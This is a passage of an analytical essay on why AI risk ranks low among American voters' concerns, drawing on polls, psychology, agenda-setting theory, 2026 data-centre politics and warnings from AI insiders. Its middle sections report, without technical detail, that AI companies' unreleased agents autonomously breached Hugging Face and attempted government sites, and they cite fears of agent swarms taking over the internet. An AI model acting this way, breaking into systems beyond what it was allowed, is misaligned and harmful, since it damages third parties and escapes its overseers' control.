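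AI's capabilities have been growing roughly exponentially on the best-known measure, the time horizon described earlier. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the horizon at 50% success doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, close to the rate in the example. Recent growth has been faster. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months, a rate that would multiply the horizon by about 48 in two years.

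METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons of individual models were much less certain. By November, METR was warning that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). For example, as of May, METR's task suite couldn't give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

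A person who expects slower change than METR's trend implies isn't necessarily making a mathematical mistake, because growth may slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. METR objects that tiny differences in early data can give such curves very different ceilings. The jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos preview in May is also hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

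It is also unclear how much progress a doubling represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated from 228 tasks that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, time horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. An office worker who sees AI mishandle a messy project may judge its usefulness in that office quite well but underestimate what it can do elsewhere.

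Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted too little progress on two AI benchmarks, and a follow-up in which they did so again. Even people who expect exponential growth can misjudge its rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a specialist recalls starting from the exponential trend and predicting a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours early that year.

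There is little good evidence that this bias makes the general public underestimate AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", but doesn't test this on anyone. Polls don't rule out the idea, because someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still expect the next two years to bring about as much change as the last two. That person would be concerned but in no hurry.

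### Large numbers of victims

The size of a catastrophe may also have surprisingly little effect on how people feel about it. Researchers call this scope insensitivity. In the best-known demonstration, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges et al., 1992) asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group was told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A common explanation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and decide what to pay based on how that image makes them feel.

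Critics pointed out that the questionnaire had also given the number of birds as a percentage of the population, which was tiny in all three cases, so respondents could reasonably treat the problems as similar. Many later surveys found that people would pay more for larger benefits, though often much less than in proportion.

PauseAI applies the idea to AI by arguing that a rational person should take a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people as seriously as the certain loss of 80 million, because the expected number of deaths is the same. Hardly anyone feels that the two are equally serious. But PauseAI's conclusion depends on multiplying harms by probabilities, and a voter might reject that method when the probability is a guess.

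In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction. But most judged going from no deaths to 80% of people dying to be worse than going from 80% to everyone dying, even though only extinction rules out recovery. More participants saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

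I find this a fairly plausible explanation of why people give the danger low priority. Many experts feel urgency because extinction is irreversible, but that adds little for someone thinking mainly about the immediate deaths. However, the study's participants weren't judging AI, and they didn't rank extinction against the cost of living.

### The finite pool of worry

A simpler explanation is that people can worry about only so much at once. The psychologist Elke Weber popularised this idea, the "finite pool of worry", in work on climate change. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) cites a study of farmers in Argentina, whose worry about political risks fell as their worry about the climate rose. On this account, an American anxious about inflation and a war has little capacity left to worry about AI.

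The pandemic was a much larger test of the "finite pool of worry" idea, and the results went against it. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that covid had reduced their concern about climate change (*Effect of the "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*). Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic but worry about it didn't (*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*). People who became more worried about covid tended to become more worried about the climate as well.

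American polls on AI show a similar pattern. Most Americans worry about every issue on Gallup's list, so one worry doesn't seem to push out the others. But people can't talk, read or vote about all of them at once, so we would expect concern about AI to stay high while AI seldom comes to mind first. Single-choice polls can't confirm this, because respondents have to pick one issue over the others.

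*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophes raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about the harms AI is already causing. This suggests that, at least within AI, one worry doesn't have to displace another. The experiments didn't test whether AI competes for attention with inflation.

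Limited attention is also the explanation that assumes the least irrationality. A family that can't pay a medical bill this month has good reason to deal with that first, especially if its members doubt that anything they do would affect AI, or that it's worth studying the subject when they each have only one vote.

### Staying calm because others seem calm

People also look to each other to decide how serious a situation is. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view but keep it to themselves because they wrongly think most others don't share it. Their silence makes the view seem less common than it is.

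In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) found that people were less likely to report a possible danger when others ignored it. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two people working for the experimenters who ignored it. A 2011 review by Fischer and colleagues confirmed that people help less often when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Smoke also requires a decision within minutes and AI does not, so the comparison is loose.

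Climate policy is a better comparison. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but that Americans on average guessed support was between 37% and 43%. People who wanted action thought they were in a minority.

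The same could be true of AI. Concern is widespread, but someone who never hears friends mention AI risk might assume that it is an eccentric worry and not bring it up either. Researchers had a similar problem. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, whom PauseAI quotes, recalls that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". A forum post, *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, describes an invented but plausible case in which a young researcher drops the slides about extinction from a talk after hearing two confident colleagues.

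The closest measurement concerns a different question about AI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that "digital minds", computers capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040, and to guess their own group's median answer. The AI research and policy experts guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. The gap may only mean that the survey attracted people with unusually high estimates. The forecasting experts, of whom there were only seven, guessed too high.

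To test whether people underestimate how much others worry about AI, a pollster would have to ask them how worried they are and how worried they think other people are. If the guesses came out far too low, publishing the real figures might get more people talking. Politicians can also underestimate how worried voters are. Van Valkengoed warned in Grist that believing climate action is unpopular can discourage both organising and legislation.

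## How do politics and the media decide how much attention AI gets?

Psychology can explain only part of the gap, because most people hear about AI risk from journalists, candidates and campaigners, who can each deal with only a few subjects at a time. In 1968 the researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared their answers with the news available to them. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. That alone doesn't show that the news shaped voters' priorities, but in later experiments Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder added coverage of a particular problem to news broadcasts, and viewers came to think that problem more important. Political scientists call this effect agenda-setting.

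News coverage of AI has grown, but much of it isn't about catastrophe. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies, mostly of coverage from before chatbots became common. The review found that reporting on AI had increased strongly, with a largely positive tone and a focus on economics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news outlets in six countries and found that they tended to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks. Readers of these outlets have probably heard more about jobs and electricity than about loss of human control.

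### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in many problems rises and falls in five stages, and that this can happen even if the problem never gets better. At first a problem worries specialists, but the public hardly notices it. Then some dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage they learn how much the solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the way things are. Interest then fades as people get discouraged or bored. Finally the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

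AI followed this pattern fairly well until 2025. Specialists had written about losing control of AI for many years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The alarm came in the first half of 2023, with the strange and hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May. Politicians soon began to talk about the drawbacks of caution, such as slower growth or losing ground to China. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good also fell between 2023 and 2025, though this is only rough evidence of the fourth stage because it measures concern rather than attention.

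In 2026 the share recovered almost completely. Downs allowed for revivals, but a theory that lets interest fall and recover at any time is hard to disprove. It also fits best when public interest changes while the problem stays much the same. AI itself changed a great deal in those three years, and its physical presence grew as companies built huge data centers in places that had never had one.

Media attention may also rise and fall separately for different AI harms, rather than in one cycle. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sorted news reports of AI harms into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went.

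### Problems, policies and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how subjects get onto the US government's agenda, and in 1984 he described three "streams" that develop mostly independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people think the government should address. The policy stream consists of specialists' proposals, and the politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. In the town with the old bridge, an inspector's report of a crack belongs to the problem stream, an engineer's design for a new bridge to the policy stream, and the election of a mayor who promised to spend money on roads to the politics stream. Kingdon said that when all three streams come together, a "window" opens briefly, and advocates who are ready can get their proposal adopted.

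In 2023 AI had a problem stream but not much of a policy stream. The statement on extinction named a danger but proposed no measure against it. By 2026 there were plenty of proposals. A week after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an op-ed about it, arguing that oversight must go beyond testing before release and cover the AI systems companies use internally (CSET (2026), in *Helen Toner*). This fits Kingdon's account, in which advocates often keep a solution ready and wait for a suitable problem. But Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns in 2026, said there was no "robust" set of answers yet for how policymakers could respond to workers' fears about AI (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

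The politics stream was weaker still. In July, Pew asked Americans which party they agreed with on each of 12 issues. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither (Daniller and colleagues). No more than 33% chose neither on any other issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI in October, but few thought either party would handle it better. A candidate could try to make AI their party's issue, or could talk about something else because voters who worry about AI have no obvious party to vote for.

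Kingdon's account is therefore right that a widely acknowledged problem can wait a long time before politics favors acting on it. Its treatment of the streams as separate fits AI less well, because AI companies disclose the incidents, propose many of the rules and, together with their investors, help pay for campaigns in both parties. Windows are also much easier to identify afterwards than to predict. The Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms may have opened one, but Kingdon's theory can't be used to predict whether they will use it for AI.

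### The runaway agents as a focusing event

Many people who worry about AI expect a frightening incident to persuade people whom arguments haven't. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written after the Bing Chat episode, says its author is "looking forward to" the next scare, because scares make sceptics take the danger more seriously. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed a more careful version of this idea in the 1990s by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A focusing event, in Birkland's sense, is sudden and fairly rare, and it harms a particular place or group of people or reveals that greater harm to them is possible. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials can't deal with it quietly. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the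 next year.

The disclosures of 2026 are the best test so far of whether this works for AI. On 21 July OpenAI said that its unreleased models were responsible for a breach at Hugging Face. PULSE's *Hugging Face breach* (2026), an automated news tracker, lists the New York Times, NBC News and Axios among the outlets that covered it. By 11 August Anthropic and Meta had disclosed autonomous hacks too (ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026)). PBS was still explaining the subject on 2 September, in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). Three weeks later the New York Times reported at least four further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, some aimed at government and university websites, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Major outlets therefore kept returning to the story for two months, which is a long time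 for a technology story during an election campaign. These reports don't show how much coverage the story got compared with the war or prices.

Gallup (2026) happened to finish its July interviews on the 19th, two days before the first disclosure, so its polls allow a before-and-after comparison. The share of people naming technology as the country's most important problem stayed at about 1% or less through September. The share naming an economic problem rose from 28% to 38% between July and August. Any effect the agents had on AI's ranking was tiny compared with an ordinary month's change in worry about the economy.

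Concern didn't jump either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's surveys, expectations of harm from AI in daily life barely changed between March and September. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was also about the same in October as in February. Anger shows the clearest increase. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But nearly two years passed between those surveys, and much of the rise could have come before July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a detailed survey of attitudes to AI that also ended on 19 July, so repeating its questions would give a cleaner comparison.

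On the available evidence, the incidents drew a lot of coverage but did very little to move AI up the public's list of concerns. Birkland's definition suggests some reasons. Cameras can film the site and victims of an oil spill, but the agents did their damage inside computer systems, and nobody died. The news also came out in pieces, often late. One attempt on a government site happened in May, but the public didn't learn of it until September. By then, another report of a runaway agent was no longer very surprising.

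The incidents seem to have mattered more to people who already followed AI. In September the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint, and specialists like Toner had a new example to argue from. This is closer to what Birkland claimed, since the theory was mainly about the agendas of governments and organised groups, and Birkland found that events had more effect where such groups were ready to use them. The theory doesn't predict that a warning shot will get the whole electorate's attention. A disaster with many deaths might still do so, but the 2026 incidents don't show whether it would.

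### Why ignoring AI can be reasonable

An earlier idea from Downs helps explain why so much news had so little effect. In 1957 he pointed out that learning about politics takes time and a single vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person might choose to stay uninformed. Economists call this rational ignorance.

The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. For a purely self-interested voter, the value of studying an issue is roughly

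*p* × *q* × *B*

where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *q* is the chance that studying leads the voter to switch to the better candidate, and *B* is what the better candidate's victory is worth to that voter. Suppose *p* is one in a million, *q* is one in ten and *B* is $100,000. The value of studying is then one cent, which wouldn't pay for reading a headline.

Voters seem to have especially good reason to skip the subject of AI, because it is technical, it changes every few months, and experts disagree about how large the danger is and when it will arrive. Some famous forecasts have also failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years,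 or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still training them. A voter who remembers such predictions might reasonably wait until the experts agree.

One reply is that many voters care about more than themselves. If the better candidate's victory were worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, *B* would be $340 billion and the value of studying would rise from one cent to $34,000. But studying has this value only if *q* is above zero. When candidates say much the same about AI, or nothing, studying it can't help anyone choose between them. Half the public agrees with neither party on AI.

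Rational ignorance can explain why individuals pay little attention to AI, but it can't show that the risk is small, because the self-interested calculation hardly depends on the size of the danger. Someone could use the same reasoning to ignore an asteroid on course for Earth, since one vote wouldn't move it. The failed forecasts don't show that the risk is small either. Simon and Hinton expected AI to advance faster than it did, but in a 2021 contest on AI benchmarks, progress was faster than forecasters expected. A poor record of prediction is a reason to be less certain about AI, including less certain that nothing will go wrong.

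Most people rely on somebody else to follow difficult subjects for them. Hardly any airline passengers read the rules on aircraft maintenance, but they assume that a regulator does. Many people seem to lack this assurance about AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes doubts about the government's oversight as widespread across ages and levels of education. People can therefore have good personal reasons not to study AI risk even when their country isn't preparing for it.

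### Data centres

AI did become an election issue in 2026 because of data centres, the warehouses full of computers needed to train and run large AI models. Five technology companies alone expected to spend more than $700 billion on data centres in the United States that year, according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. As the companies looked for land further into rural areas, conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups found themselves on the same side against the data centres.

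American opinion on data centres turned quickly. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. In early 2026 a majority still supported building them in the country, though many people admitted to knowing little about them (E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*). By August 65% opposed having one in their community, including 52% of Republicans, according to the survey team's own account in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Candidates' online posts about data centres also went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026, according to a Washington Post study (Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026)).

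On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted to restrict them won 46 (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). Others counted 40 wins for that side out of 41 measures. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans (PBS News, 2026, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*).

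Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the CBS exit polls, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Other surveys from around election day suggest they mattered much less.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, in Lundry | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
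| CBS exit poll | Data centres were a major factor | Over half |
| AP Voter Poll, in Lundry | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, late October, in Lundry | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election, in Mills | AI drove the vote | 1% |

The two exit polls may not be independent, because NBC and CBS have usually shared one set of interviews. Most of the remaining spread comes from question wording, which TrueDot tested directly. It asked a random half of its 1,952 voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably preferred a low number, but that can't explain a 24-point gap between two random halves. The CBS figure is real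 evidence that voters disliked data centres, but weak evidence that the issue decided many votes.

It is also hard to say whether the issue helped the winners. In Ohio, people who opposed a local data centre tended to vote for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race (CBS News (2026)), but Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres anyway. Even Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres as well, which left less to argue about.

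Most of the obstacles that keep AI risk off the agenda don't apply to data centres. A resident can see the site and doesn't need to understand machine learning to have an opinion about it. The remedy is simple, since a council can refuse permission or a town can vote for a ban. One person's vote can also matter. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, 53% of 627 voters supported adopting zoning rules, which was the only way to get a say over a planned data centre. If about 20 people had switched sides, the measure would have failed.

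Opposition to data centres is also strongest close to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town.

### Does this carry over to catastrophic risk?

Lundry concludes that the vote was about electricity bills, the part of the cost of living that people could vote against. In the TrueDot survey, higher bills were the most common worry about data centres, at 23%, compared with 15% for harms from AI. But a Harvard poll in April suggested that people cared more about what a data centre would do to life in their community than about their bills (Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026)). When people explained their opposition in their own words in the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their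 quality of life. These reasons are all local and material, and a person could hold any of them without having a view on loss of human control.

There are signs of a wider unease. Mamo heard voters complain less about any particular use of AI than about a world that was "spinning faster". Some people in focus groups wondered whether data centres would help companies spy on them. AI came last among the things that drove votes in Cygnal's poll, but when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside drug makers and health insurers. Mills also quotes Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, who thinks that general anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres but warns against dismissing their more practical objections as irrational.

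The clearest evidence that opposition to data centres doesn't carry over to AI development comes from supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. In an October CNBC poll, nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one (Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026)). So at least a quarter of them must want AI development to continue without supporting a data centre near their home. Democrats oppose local data centres by 80% to 4%, and those opponents may more often also want to slow AI down, but the published figures don't show this.

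The backlash could still affect catastrophic risk indirectly. If enough towns refuse data centres, AI companies will have less computing power than they planned, at least until they build elsewhere. Politicians have also learned that standing up to the AI industry can be popular, and the August survey report argues that this gives Democrats a reason to take up AI regulation more broadly. But the rules that would satisfy these voters are mostly about electricity, water and land. A company could pay its neighbours' power bills and perhaps win many of them over without making its models any safer.

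## Do warnings from AI companies and scientists persuade people?

Few people can check a claim about losing control of AI for themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the person making it. The people who warn of catastrophe want different things, and some have billions of dollars at stake.

### Who is warning, and what they want

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, have comparatively little to sell. Hinton left Google that year so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio works at a university and a nonprofit. In October 2025 both called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Neither is completely disinterested. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to design safer AI systems and needs donors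 who think today's systems are dangerous. But both men made their reputations with the kind of AI they now warn about, so the warning must be uncomfortable to give.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that depends on donations, and they have a book to sell. They also have a non-financial bias, because after so many years of giving the same warning, they would find it hard to conclude that they had been wrong.

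Employees who quit in protest usually ask for outsiders to have more say over what the companies do. Some risk losing money by speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing seemed likely to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares away.

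Of the groups issuing warnings, the heads of AI companies ask for the least. They want development to continue, but more slowly, with outside checks and preferably with rules that also bind their competitors. They know more about unreleased systems than the others do, and they have by far the most to gain or lose from how the public and the government react.

### September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure of competition, but didn't claim it was fake. Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies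 shouldn't make such a decision alone.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

Coxon's warning reached a very large audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw the posts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports more than 115 million views of the resignation post, but X can count several views from one person, so fewer people may have seen it. Many of the viewers presumably weren't American.

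Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. The first was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

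Amodei had thought that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. The models of 2026 could teach them a great deal, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposed a plan:

1. Each leading company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this straight away, whatever its rivals did.
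2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need help from governments, since some agreements of this kind could be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. For the international step, Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be among the hardest.

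The heads of two rival companies agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei on a slowdown the same day. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators in too. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk had something to gain. The agreement had been building for months. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in June, that Altman had said in late July that developers might have to brake voluntarily, and that Amodei had signed the summer's petition by AI company employees.

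But the industry wasn't united. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before Amodei's essay, and Altman accepted that measures such as monitoring would slow progress.

President Trump replied on Sunday that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argued that the companies were free to slow down by themselves and didn't need an exemption from antitrust limits on agreements between competitors "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also opposed a government approval process.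 He thought companies already had a reason to be careful because product liability lets people sue over harm from a product.

This is a version of the older charge of regulatory capture, where companies get the government to write rules that suit them and keep smaller competitors out. Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, Bolt (2026) presented the new argument to conservative readers as proof that the companies weren't serious. Altman accepted part of the new argument and said OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

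Amodei also had critics who wanted more regulation than Sacks did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous and accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf saw no good reason to let the industry police itself.

### What the companies did next

On 29 September the heads of the leading American AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page agreement on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the agreement calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it. Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg had rejected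 a coordinated slowdown, so the agreement can't have required much slowing down. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

Anthropic carried out its own pledge fairly quickly. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements. It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to several more, including Hugging Face.

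METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also make it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Readers who distrust Anthropic can now rely on METR instead, but they still can't see most of the evidence, and Sacks had already questioned METR's independence in September.

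OpenAI took longer and promised less, signing agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman pledged. Apollo Research, for example, gets a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In the first phase of its work, METR will look for misbehaviour only in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.

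By late November both companies had given outsiders access, to different degrees, though neither was legally required to. It's much less clear that they had slowed down. On the day of the White House agreement, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and Altman said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, it was reportedly raising at least $30 billion from private investors.

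### A costly warning or an advertisement?

People who find the warnings credible usually argue that someone who gives up money to say a technology is dangerous probably means it. Coxon, for example, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

Sceptics reply that most of the warnings come from people who sell the technology. A company that says its next model might take over the internet is also claiming that the model will be extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype.

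Economists have a simple way to think about this, which goes back to Michael Spence's work on signalling in the 1970s. A statement is good evidence of what someone believes only if a person who didn't believe it would be much less likely to make it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company head sincerely fears a catastrophe. You expect a sincere head to issue a public warning with a probability of 90%, and an insincere one to do so with a probability of 60%, because warnings bring attention. After the warning, the chance that this head is sincere is

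0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

which is hardly more than before. Now take an employee about whom you are equally unsure. Perhaps one in ten sincere employees would quit before their shares vested and say why in public, but only one in a hundred insincere ones. If the employee does quit, the chance of sincerity rises from 50% to 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a resignation can be much stronger evidence than an essay, even if the two contain the same claims.

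Coxon's sacrifice wasn't complete. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he gains if frightening talk raises the value of every AI company. But profit seems an unlikely motive for accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, since the accusation could just as easily prompt regulators to act against the company.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what pressure would do in future. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what an insider fears, but not of a hidden failure at Anthropic. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate. His admission that Anthropic lacks a plan is more striking, because an employer would be unlikely to want a senior researcher to publicize that.

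In a 1951 study, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. They credited an article on atomic submarines, for instance, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they thought the source was trustworthy, compared with 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claim better than where it came from. Later researchers found this delayed effect only under certain conditions, but it suggests that a warning from a distrusted company head may sometimes have more influence than a poll taken that week would show.

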